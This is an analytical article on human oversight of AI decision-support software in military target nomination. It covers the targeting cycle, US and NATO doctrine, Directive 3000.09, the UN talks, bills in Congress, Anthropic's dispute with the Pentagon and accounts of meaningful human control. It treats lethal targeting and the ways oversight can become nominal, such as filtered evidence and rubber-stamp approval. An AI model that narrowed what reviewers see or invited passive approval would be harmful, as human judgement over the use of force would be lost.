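# Human oversight of AI-assisted target nomination

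## How a target is nominated and approved

In target nomination, military staff formally propose a person, object or place for the list of targets that a commander may approve for attack. Armed forces now use software for much of the work before nomination. Programs detect vehicles in drone video, match records across databases, score people for suspected membership of an armed group, and suggest which targets to strike first and with what weapon. If the nomination is wrong, a bomb can land exactly where the crew aimed it and still hit the wrong building. To reduce this risk, policy usually requires a human to approve each strike.

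How much that approval can achieve depends on the procedure around it. Two public manuals, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) for US forces and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), describe similar six-phase cycles that run from the commander's objectives to the assessment of damage. The cycle remains in use. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) covers it in ten training days for US and allied staff, with lessons on vetting, validation and prioritised lists. The manuals describe how the procedure should run, and Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) adds the experience of more than fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, commanders and legal advisers.

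### A weapons store, step by step

Suppose analysts suspect that an armed group keeps rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. The building will not move, so staff can use deliberate targeting, the slow, planned form of the targeting cycle.

In phase 1 the joint force commander, who leads the land, sea and air forces in the operation, sets objectives, priorities and limits. Before that, in a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, the political body where the member states sit, approves broad sets of targets. Ekelhof gives military supplies and storage facilities as one example. The decision that weapons stores are worth attacking is therefore made before anyone looks at the warehouse.

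In phase 2, target development, analysts begin by studying the whole system to which a rocket store belongs, including who supplies the rockets, which roads they travel and how quickly the group could replace them. This can take many months. Once the analysts pick out the warehouse, they open an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages that hold the intelligence, planning and legal information on that building. US doctrine uses the word "nomination" for two different steps. A "target development nomination" proposes the warehouse for further study, and a later nomination proposes it for attack in a particular period. When the folder meets a set standard of detail, staff move the warehouse to a list of candidate targets.

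The next step may be vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, such as whether a building really is a rocket store and what else happens inside. In the United States, intelligence agencies do this work, and Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* names the CIA and the National Security Agency among them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional because checking every target would overload the agencies. The commander requests it where staff see a high risk that they have misread a target's function, or where civilians may also use the site. An unfavourable result does not bind the commander. NATO leaves vetting to its member nations, and its own intelligence staff carry out a "quality control" of the evidence instead.

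Ekelhof is stricter, arguing that staff should vet every target before nominating it because intelligence ages during the months of analysis and a skipped check can lead to an unlawful attack. A further weakness of the US rule is that it directs scrutiny to buildings that someone already has doubts about. If analysts are confident but wrong about a building, the rule doesn't require anyone to check it.

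The next step is validation, which checks that attacking the target would serve the mission and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, the orders that fix when and how a force may fire. In NATO, the commander or a delegate chairs a target validation board, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. The folder is the main record of the case for attack. NATO also counts the credibility of the sources as part of validation, so the two checks overlap more than their definitions suggest. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if the approval carries conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and other protected sites belong on a separate no-strike list.

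The air, land or naval command that wants the warehouse destroyed then nominates it for a given period, often the time covered by one set of air mission orders. Staff merge the nominations from all commands, rank them, and mark where on the list aircraft and munitions will probably run out. In phase 3, specialists match a weapon to the target and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the incidental harm to civilians and civilian property.

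The commander decides in phase 4, after staff have condensed each folder into a short target brief. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the joint force commander normally hears a summary of the whole plan. The commander can approve the draft list, reject it or approve it with changes. Ekelhof describes a more detailed process, in which a working group reviews the targets several times before the chief targeteer, the legal adviser and the director of operations present them to the commander, who approves, refuses or suspends them. Both accounts can be true, since the time a commander spends on one target presumably depends on how many others are on the list that day. NATO calls for formal records of the decisions and the advice behind them, especially in phases 2 and 4.

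In phase 5 a unit receives the order and plans the mission. Its planners have direct access to the detailed target information and the reasoning behind the nomination, so they may see more of the evidence than the commander who approved the strike. They must confirm that the target is still at the location listed in its folder and still worth attacking. Under NATO doctrine, those who carry out the attack must cancel or suspend it if the objective turns out not to be military.

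Phase 6 is the assessment of whether the bomb hit, whether it destroyed the rockets, and whether the site needs a second strike. NATO doctrine also includes tracking civilian casualties. Ekelhof warns that harm to civilians may not be visible from the air and that investigators may have to visit the site to find it. The results inform phase 1 of the next round.

### A target that appears suddenly

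Suppose a drone crew sees men loading what look like rockets onto a lorry. The lorry may be gone within minutes. Staff handle such cases through dynamic targeting, which normally covers the current 24 hours of operations and has its own six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A sensor picks up the lorry. Operators then confirm what it is and where it is, estimate how long it will stay exposed, and keep it in view. In the "target" step, operations staff validate it against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement, estimate the collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain a decision. The last two steps are the attack and a first look at the result.

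A sudden target raises the same legal questions as the warehouse, but there is much less material for answering them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour but accept that staff may know the target in less detail, and they treat it as fully developed once the intelligence meets the operational and legal requirements. The person who decides may have only a video feed, a map, a check against the target lists and any guidance the commander issued beforehand. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete every step from detection to attack with much less coordination.

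For the most urgent targets, such as an enemy leader whom a force has just located, the manual advises commanders to decide as much as possible in advance, including which targets qualify, how much risk to civilians they will accept and which subordinate may give the order. Commanders may therefore make part of the judgement about a particular target before their force has found it.

### Where software enters

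Militaries turned to software largely because they had more data than their analysts could review. Ekelhof wrote in 2018 that watching a single drone's video feed took at least three technicians. Analysts spent about 80 percent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the counts into spreadsheets, and they could process only 10 to 15 percent of the material. Project Maven, a US programme, set out to automate that work with software that identified and labelled activity in the video. It led to the Maven Smart System, which US forces now use in targeting.

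This kind of detection serves both routes because it can add to the warehouse's folder or raise the first alert about the lorry. Database matching helps locate and identify what the detector has found. Ekelhof describes a program under development at the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping that would work out where a photograph was taken, so that a picture of a missile launcher on social media could lead to the launcher within minutes. Other programs score people by comparing their recorded traits and contacts with a pattern that supposedly marks members of an armed group, and report those whose score passes a threshold. Ranking software can then order the candidates by priority. The part of the cycle that deals with weapons has been automated longest. By 2018 US forces already had a standard program for estimating a weapon's effect on a target and another for estimating collateral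 damage.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) sort the functions of such software into three kinds: describing a situation, such as by filtering and flagging information; forecasting, for example, where enemy troops will move; and recommending an action. Filtering is harder to check than a recommendation to strike, which looks like the most consequential function but is at least visible to the person who receives it. If the software shows the analyst a clip of men carrying crates into the warehouse and leaves out a clip of families carrying bags of flour out of it, no one later in the process will know that there was conflicting evidence to weigh. Ekelhof argues on similar grounds that software that determines what people see can matter as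 much as software directly linked to the release of a weapon, and perhaps more.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

The programs above are all decision-support systems, meaning software that informs or advises the people who decide on the use of force but does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. It relies on a target profile, a set of features and conditions by which it recognises something as a target. It need not involve AI, and some definitions include landmines.

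Blanchard and Bruun note that autonomous weapons operate only while a force carries out a mission, whereas decision-support systems can work in several phases of the targeting cycle, including the early ones in which staff build the target lists. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier can attack it at once, but the same mistake by a decision-support system kills people only if a human acts on it. The whole case for treating decision support as the safer technology depends on that extra step, which protects people only to the extent that the human is ready to disagree with the system. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a person who relies too heavily on the system can become a "passive approver" of its recommendations, and that the line between the two technologies can blur in practice.

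When a human is "in the loop", no attack proceeds until that person approves it. Ekelhof mentions uncrewed combat aircraft that reportedly can identify a threat on their own and then send the data to an operator, who approves or refuses the attack. When a human is "on the loop", the system acts without waiting for approval, but a supervising human can stop it. A Patriot battery, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, fits this description when it runs in its fully automated mode under an operator who can intervene. Neither phrase specifies how long the human has, what evidence is on the screen or whether refusal is a realistic option, so a commander who studies the warehouse folder for an hour and an officer who accepts a recommendation in a few seconds are both in the loop.

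### What the human has to judge

The law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, gives the approval its content. Three of its duties bear directly on each attack.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A warehouse is a lawful target if it is full of rockets but not if it is full of grain. When there is doubt, NATO doctrine presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation to that sentence in 2021, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. Two allies reviewing the same target folder with the same doubts could therefore start from different defaults.

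An attack on a target that passes that test must also be proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If the warehouse holds a handful of old rockets and shares a wall with a crowded block of flats, an attack that would bring down the flats is unlawful even though the rockets are a military objective. Software can estimate how far the blast will reach, but it cannot settle whether destroying the rockets justifies the expected deaths, which both manuals leave to the commander. NATO doctrine treats the damage estimate as an aid to that judgement, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding such a strike by a numerical process alone.

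Precautions in attack are the practical steps of doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means and methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the facts change. For example, if a market next to a targeted warehouse closes at dusk, the attacker should strike at night where feasible.

All three duties depend on facts that someone else has gathered. Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting, and describes the process as a long chain in which a decision at one link limits the options at the others. A long chain gives many people a chance to catch a mistake, and good software could leave them better informed than before. But by the time the list reaches the commander, staff and software have already settled the class of target, the choice of building, the depth of the checks and the contents of the brief.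 The commander's approval may still be a judgement about the warehouse, or it may only be consent to those earlier decisions.

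## What laws and policies require of the human

The law of war binds a commander whatever tools the staff used to prepare the target list, but it includes little about how a person should work with targeting software. Governments have begun to add narrower rules, but most are for autonomous weapons. Those rules apply when a force designs or buys a weapon and when a unit uses it in phase 5 of the targeting cycle. They mostly don't cover software that helps staff build the target list in phase 2.

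### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon, unlike an autonomous one, engages only targets that an operator has selected.

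Officials sometimes present the directive as a promise that a human approves every attack. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed department official says that under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities.

The directive contains no such requirement. Its central duty falls on designers, who must make judgement possible, but a crew could still use a well-designed weapon thoughtlessly. A separate clause requires those who authorise or operate the weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive's call for "appropriate" human judgement is also open to interpretation, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The judgement concerns "the use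 of force", which can mean the decision to send a weapon on a mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes this judgement as broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, which need not include manual control of it.

Suppose a commander launches a munition that circles over empty desert for forty minutes and attacks any air-defence radar it detects. The commander has weighed the place, the time and the type of target, which may well be an appropriate level of judgement. But the attack would break a human-in-the-loop rule, because nobody looks at the radar before the munition strikes it. An officer who approves fifty strikes after a glance at each would satisfy that rule while exercising hardly any judgement.

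The directive relies mainly on testing and on approval by senior officials. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch off its functions.

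Under the Pentagon's directive, an autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are several kinds of autonomous weapon. These include weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire at objects rather than people. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

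The directive's most important line for target nomination excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". If an armed drone carries software that points out vehicles to its operator, the software is part of a weapon, so the directive covers it. If the same software runs at headquarters and adds the same vehicles to a list of candidate targets, the exclusion appears to apply. The directive's testing rules would then cover only the drone's software, although the same error could enter the targeting cycle either way.

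The department adopted five ethical principles for all its AI in February 2020, and the directive repeats them. These principles apply to nomination software at headquarters. Staff must exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for how they use AI, and the department must test each system for well-defined uses. But the principles do not name an official who must approve a nomination system before use or specify what evidence a reviewer must see.

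On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, and no replacement for the 2023 text appears to have been published. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared the department would move too fast and change policy without considering the consequences. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was less worried because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he still saw a case for Congress to write the human role into law.

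Allied policies use similarly flexible words. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes a British rule of November 2024 that calls for "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO principle that calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. NATO wrote its principles for AI in defence generally, so they should cover a program that nominates targets as well as a weapon that attacks them. But they are as general as the American principles, so two allies could claim to follow them while giving their reviewers very different amounts of time and evidence.

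### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons there for more than ten years, and a group of government experts now does the detailed work. The group's chair has circulated a draft text that describes these weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. UN guidance uses the same three verbs. The draft also addresses human judgement and automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

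Whether such a text would cover target nomination depends largely on the word "engage". The description covers systems that identify, select and engage targets. A program that identifies a building and selects it from thousands of others falls outside that description if a person must then approve the strike and a crew must carry it out, because the program has not engaged the target. A warning about automation bias in an instrument on autonomous weapons would therefore chiefly protect the judgement of people who decide whether to activate a weapon and who supervise it afterwards. It would not cover a reviewer who works through a machine-made list all day, though that reviewer is at least as exposed to the same bias.

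The convention's member states had to decide at the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026 whether to open formal negotiations on a binding treaty, but they did not agree to open them. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that the 128 parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. They will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

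Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Most of the participating governments agreed that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". States and scholars still dispute what that standard means. The Cove records that 42 states had endorsed the same phrase in a joint statement in September 2025, and that Australia was not among them.

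The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Another reason for its position, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer, is that some defence leaders believe the country may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs the technology. In an earlier working paper, it had also said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

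Russia's legal argument is partly right, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every attack, with or without AI. But a general duty to verify a target does not settle who must verify it, or at what point before the attack. A commander who approves an area and one who studies a single building can both claim to have verified the target. A treaty could settle that question for autonomous weapons. However, the convention works by consensus, so any text must be acceptable even to states that would prefer no treaty. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it diluted. Both descriptions are fair, since the group now has a mandate to draft an instrument but no guarantee that it will bind any state.

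### Proposals in the US Congress

Some proposals in Congress go further than the UN talks in one respect, by directly covering the choice of targets. On 17 July 2026 Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Republican, introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in the House of Representatives. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. It would exempt missile defence, presumably because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to decide.

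Because of the word "or" in that clause, oversight alone might be enough. A supervisor who watches an autonomous weapon and can stop it might then satisfy the rule without approving any attack. The sponsors say they want humans to make the final decision, but the quoted words may not guarantee that.

A second provision of the bill applies to target nomination. For the first five years after the bill became law, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. US doctrine leaves vetting optional, but this provision would in effect require it for every AI-generated target, even those everyone is confident about.

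The value of the check depends on the second source. Suppose software proposes a building because an old military database wrongly lists it as a barracks. An analyst who looks it up in the same database, which people compiled by hand, has used a source without AI but will find the same mistake. Outdated data reportedly contributed to the US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. A rule that required independent evidence, such as recent observation of the site, would be stronger than one that required only evidence without AI, but it would take more of the analysts' time that the software was supposed to save.

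The defence bill that Congress must pass each year became the main vehicle for the other proposals. The House Armed Services Committee's version would have the Pentagon extend its policy on autonomous weapons to AI that does not fire anything. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the new guidelines would cover systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The text specifically names target development, phase 2 of the targeting cycle, and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The provision is the most direct attempt among these measures to close the gap left by the directive's exclusion, although the Pentagon would decide what the guidelines say.

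The Senate Armed Services Committee took a different approach in the draft it completed in June, much of which would turn the existing directive into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also require systems to allow human supervision and intervention, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A central register would collect failures and near misses. The draft would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but it does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

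Under the Senate draft, according to NOTUS, the military could not use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive applies to weapons. The draft does not define that judgment. Its record-keeping requirement may be more useful, because an investigator could compare what the system reported with what the reviewer approved. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that the systems work as expected, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

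None of these proposals was law when the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. That text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has no heading on AI in target development in its research and testing title. Negotiators may have placed the House proposal in another title, so its survival is unconfirmed. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act appeared only five days before the House passed its version of the defence bill, and no separate vote on it is known.

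The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of House members, held a hearing on the subject in September 2026. The commission can call witnesses and draw attention to a problem, but it cannot amend bills or send them to the floor.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also set limits through its terms of sale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios, tensions over these limits grew after US forces used AI in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026.

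In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic give it access for all lawful uses, and raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply chain risk, and the company went to court.

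Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. If a model makes mistakes that its developers cannot predict, a soldier or a civilian may die before anyone notices the fault. On this view, developers know their models' weaknesses best and should not sell them for uses they consider unsafe.

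The Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude for the two purposes in question, but argued that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. It argued that the law and the department's own policies already set the limits, and that officers answer for breaches of them. A supplier's veto could also leave a unit without software its plans depend on. CSIS similarly proposes that the military own its most important targeting software, so that a chief executive cannot interrupt its use.

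Both arguments have some merit. A supplier may reasonably refuse to sell a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail. But a contract is a weak basis for public rules on the use of force, because the company can change its terms and the government can switch suppliers. The June memorandum has since strengthened the government's position by requiring agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, as Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

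Anthropic's disputed restriction on fully autonomous weapons was also narrower than the publicity suggested. Suppose a model reads thousands of intercepted messages, ranks forty buildings as likely command posts and drafts a brief on each. An officer approves all forty, and aircraft bomb them. The restriction would permit this because a human approved every strike, even though the model shaped almost everything the officer knew about the buildings. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign in Iran.

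The Pentagon's appeal to existing law and policy did not fill the gap either, because it leads back to Directive 3000.09, which excludes software that is not part of a weapon. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so two parties could sign the same ban and expect different things from it.

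*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) shows why the information behind a decision matters as much as the right to make it. Ramos, an infantry leader, describes a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave the order to fire, but the shots hit the wrong location and wounded two American soldiers. Ramos concludes that AI may inform a lethal decision in close combat but must never make it, because machines calculate and do not judge.

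The episode supports that conclusion less than it might seem. A human made the decision carefully, under heavy pressure, and still got it wrong because every source pointed to the same wrong answer, so a ban on machine decisions would have changed nothing. Ramos also thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped. But software that combined them badly could have made a false picture more convincing, even though a human would still have made the decision.

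### Whether weapons rules should cover decision support

Supporters of common rules for autonomous weapons and decision-support software argue that the same error can cause a wrongful death with either. If software misidentifies a bakery as a rocket workshop, the people inside can be killed whether the software releases the bomb or an officer does so on its advice. Those who would exempt decision support assume that the officer will catch the mistake, but the exemption removes much of the testing that might show whether officers catch such mistakes.

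The present boundary also gives developers and forces an incentive to avoid scrutiny. They can move a system from the strictest category to a far less regulated one by adding one approval button between the software and the weapon, without making the system more accurate. Clark writes in Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning involves many specialists who check each other's work, whereas an AI system may combine their tasks in a way that nobody can follow. A force that replaces several planners with one program may therefore lose checks that rules never required because the planners already provided them.

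CSIS proposes to solve the problem by redefining autonomous weapons to include any software that commands weapons and can select and engage targets without further human intervention. CSIS says this would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", but that description is much broader than the definition. A program that only recommends targets can lead to a kill, yet it does not engage them without a human, so the proposed definition would still exempt most nomination software. The proposal is better suited to a future in which software directs drone swarms than to a headquarters where officers approve target lists.

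A strong practical objection to common rules is that they could cover too many programs, since almost any program can influence an attack. A translation tool changes what an analyst understands, and a weather forecast may determine which night aircraft fly. If three senior officials had to approve every such program before development and again before use, they would have little time to examine the dangerous ones. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight by Congress but doubts that it would loosen restrictions quickly enough as the software improves.

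Stricter rules could also make some attacks worse. Software that detects a school beside a proposed target, or an error in an old database, can save lives. A slow approval process would delay that software along with the rest, and staff would keep using whatever they had before.

Another objection is that testing decision-support software alone would miss part of the risk, because the result also depends on the person who reads the output. A weapon test, by contrast, can establish whether a munition hits the right kind of object within a set area. This difference is a reason to design different tests for decision support rather than to go without them.

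The dispute is narrower than it first appears. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review but still requires designers to test them, make their controls understandable and use data sources that staff can audit. Nomination software could come under the same duties without a personal decision by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. The House proposal could lead to such a rule, and its reference to systems that "materially influence" decisions could exclude weather forecasts if the Pentagon defines the phrase carefully. Even then, the duties would fall mostly on the people who build and buy the software, and a commander could still give the reviewer of a well-tested, auditable system only twenty seconds to decide.

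## When human judgement counts as meaningful

A reviewer who has twenty seconds to approve a strike is still a human in the loop, but may not have exercised human judgement, which means personally assessing, from the facts of the case, whether the attack is lawful and right. Since 2013, philosophers, lawyers and military analysts have debated this mostly under the heading of "meaningful human control", the disputed standard that human involvement in an attack must be more than nominal. Most of them had autonomous weapons in mind, but a person approving targets proposed by software can just as easily be present and contribute nothing.

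### The argument that approval is enough

The case for relying on approval has three steps:

1. No attack goes ahead until a human approves it.
2. Anyone who can approve an attack can also refuse it.
3. Anyone who could have refused an attack, but approved it, has judged that it should go ahead.

If all three are true, a human has judged every attack.

The first step states the rule, so it holds wherever a force obeys the rule. The second is formally true, since a screen with an "approve" button normally has a "reject" button too. In practice, though, rejecting a target may be harder than approving one, because an officer may have to explain a rejection, but not an approval, to a superior while aircraft wait.

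The third step fails even if refusing has no downside for the person. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon. The person could refuse to press the button, but has no view on whether the weapon should fire because they don't know what it will hit. The power to refuse means that the outcome depended on the person, but not that the person assessed anything.

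An officer who could have reviewed a target but approved it without looking has judged badly and should take the blame. But blame after the strike does not protect the people in the building, and sometimes the officer had no chance to review the target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If an officer lacked these, a conviction would be unfair and hard to obtain. A rule that requires human approval without giving people the means to judge may therefore not even ensure that someone can be held responsible.

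### Control without judgement

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, an April 2026 essay on international law, Villar attributes the mistake to confusing control with judgement. Control concerns human agency, including the ability to intervene in time, while judgement means applying the law of war to the particular circumstances. A guard who can cut the power to a missile battery has control, even if they don't know what it is firing at. An analyst who knows that a warehouse holds only grain can judge a strike on it unlawful without being able to stop it.

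A human-in-the-loop rule provides control. Villar argues that the debate on autonomous weapons focused on control and neglected judgement, which made decision-support systems look like the acceptable alternative. The public sees a person authorising each target and assumes that person has taken care to spare civilians.

Villar also claims, more specifically, that software which generates its own target profiles deprives the approver of context. A machine-learning system finds features that occur together in its data, then presents the people or objects that share them as ready for attack. Those features may have little to do with what the law requires. For example, a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection only while that participation lasts. A man who carried ammunition to a firing position on Monday may be protected again on Thursday, but a profile built from a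 month of phone contacts could look the same on both days. An officer who sees only that the man matches the profile cannot tell whether he is protected.

Villar does not object to software that only displays the information a force has gathered, because the officer can still assess it. This suggests that the claim about profiles depends on what else the officer can see. It is strong if the screen shows only a match, and weaker if the officer can open the footage and messages behind it. Human staff also remove context when they condense a folder into a short brief for a commander, but the commander can ask the analyst what the brief left out. There may be nobody who can explain why a learned model produced a particular match.

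### What the rival accounts require

Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. According to Horowitz and Scharre, the group set three requirements for it. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the effects of the weapon, and why a specific object was suggested as a target. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. A human-in-the-loop rule secures only the positive action. The requirement to know why an object was suggested applies directly to target nomination, although the group was writing about weapons.

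The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts critical of autonomous weapons, went further in 2014. It wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a means of calling off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre consider this unrealistic because soldiers have attacked places they could not fully see, with projectiles they could not recall, since at least the invention of the catapult. Under their own standard, operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and the operators trained, so that they can control it effectively. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range can meet this standard even though all the information comes from sensors and computers.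 Operators may also rely on other people's decisions, provided that they do not trust them blindly.

Horowitz and Scharre argue that a definition is impractical if it rules out weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. This makes their standard easier for governments to accept, but it rests on the assumption that existing practice involves enough judgement. Ekelhof casts doubt on that assumption in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot with orders to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain, when the pilot will probably never see the target. The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, a collateral damage estimate, a recommended weapon, an aim point and the weather forecast. The aircraft's computer suggests when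 to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses whether the attack is lawful.

The pilot's role in this routine crewed mission looks uncomfortably like that of the person with the light bulb. Ekelhof concludes that it may be better to ask whether the military organisation exercises meaningful control than whether the pilot does, since other people chose the compound, checked the intelligence and weighed the expected civilian harm. On this view, control is spread over the whole targeting process.

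Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* extends the idea of meaningful human judgement to the engineers, who shape later decisions when they select training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders then decide where, when and against what to use the system. Operators, whom the public tends to regard as the final safeguard, may have the least control of the three groups. They may be tired or overloaded, and the screen may hide how uncertain the system is.

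Spreading control in this way risks everyone assuming that someone else has made the judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly where their system fails but expect commanders to use it sensibly. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs, but overestimate the system because they lack training. As a result, no one both understands the system and feels responsible for what it does.

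Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions to prevent this. They draw on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for an action when the way they decided on it responds to reasons and is their own. The first condition, "tracking", extends this responsiveness to machines by requiring a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, it should report children at a target if, and only if, they are there. It must also respond correctly in situations other than the actual one, because a correct answer can be luck. In one experiment, an image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A program that identified rocket stores by lorries arriving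 at night could similarly mistake a bakery for a rocket store.

The second condition, "tracing", requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and likely effects, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. That person need not be present at the attack. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is still responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink. An attack can meet both conditions and still be unlawful. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage is guilty of a crime, even though the weapon is under meaningful human control.

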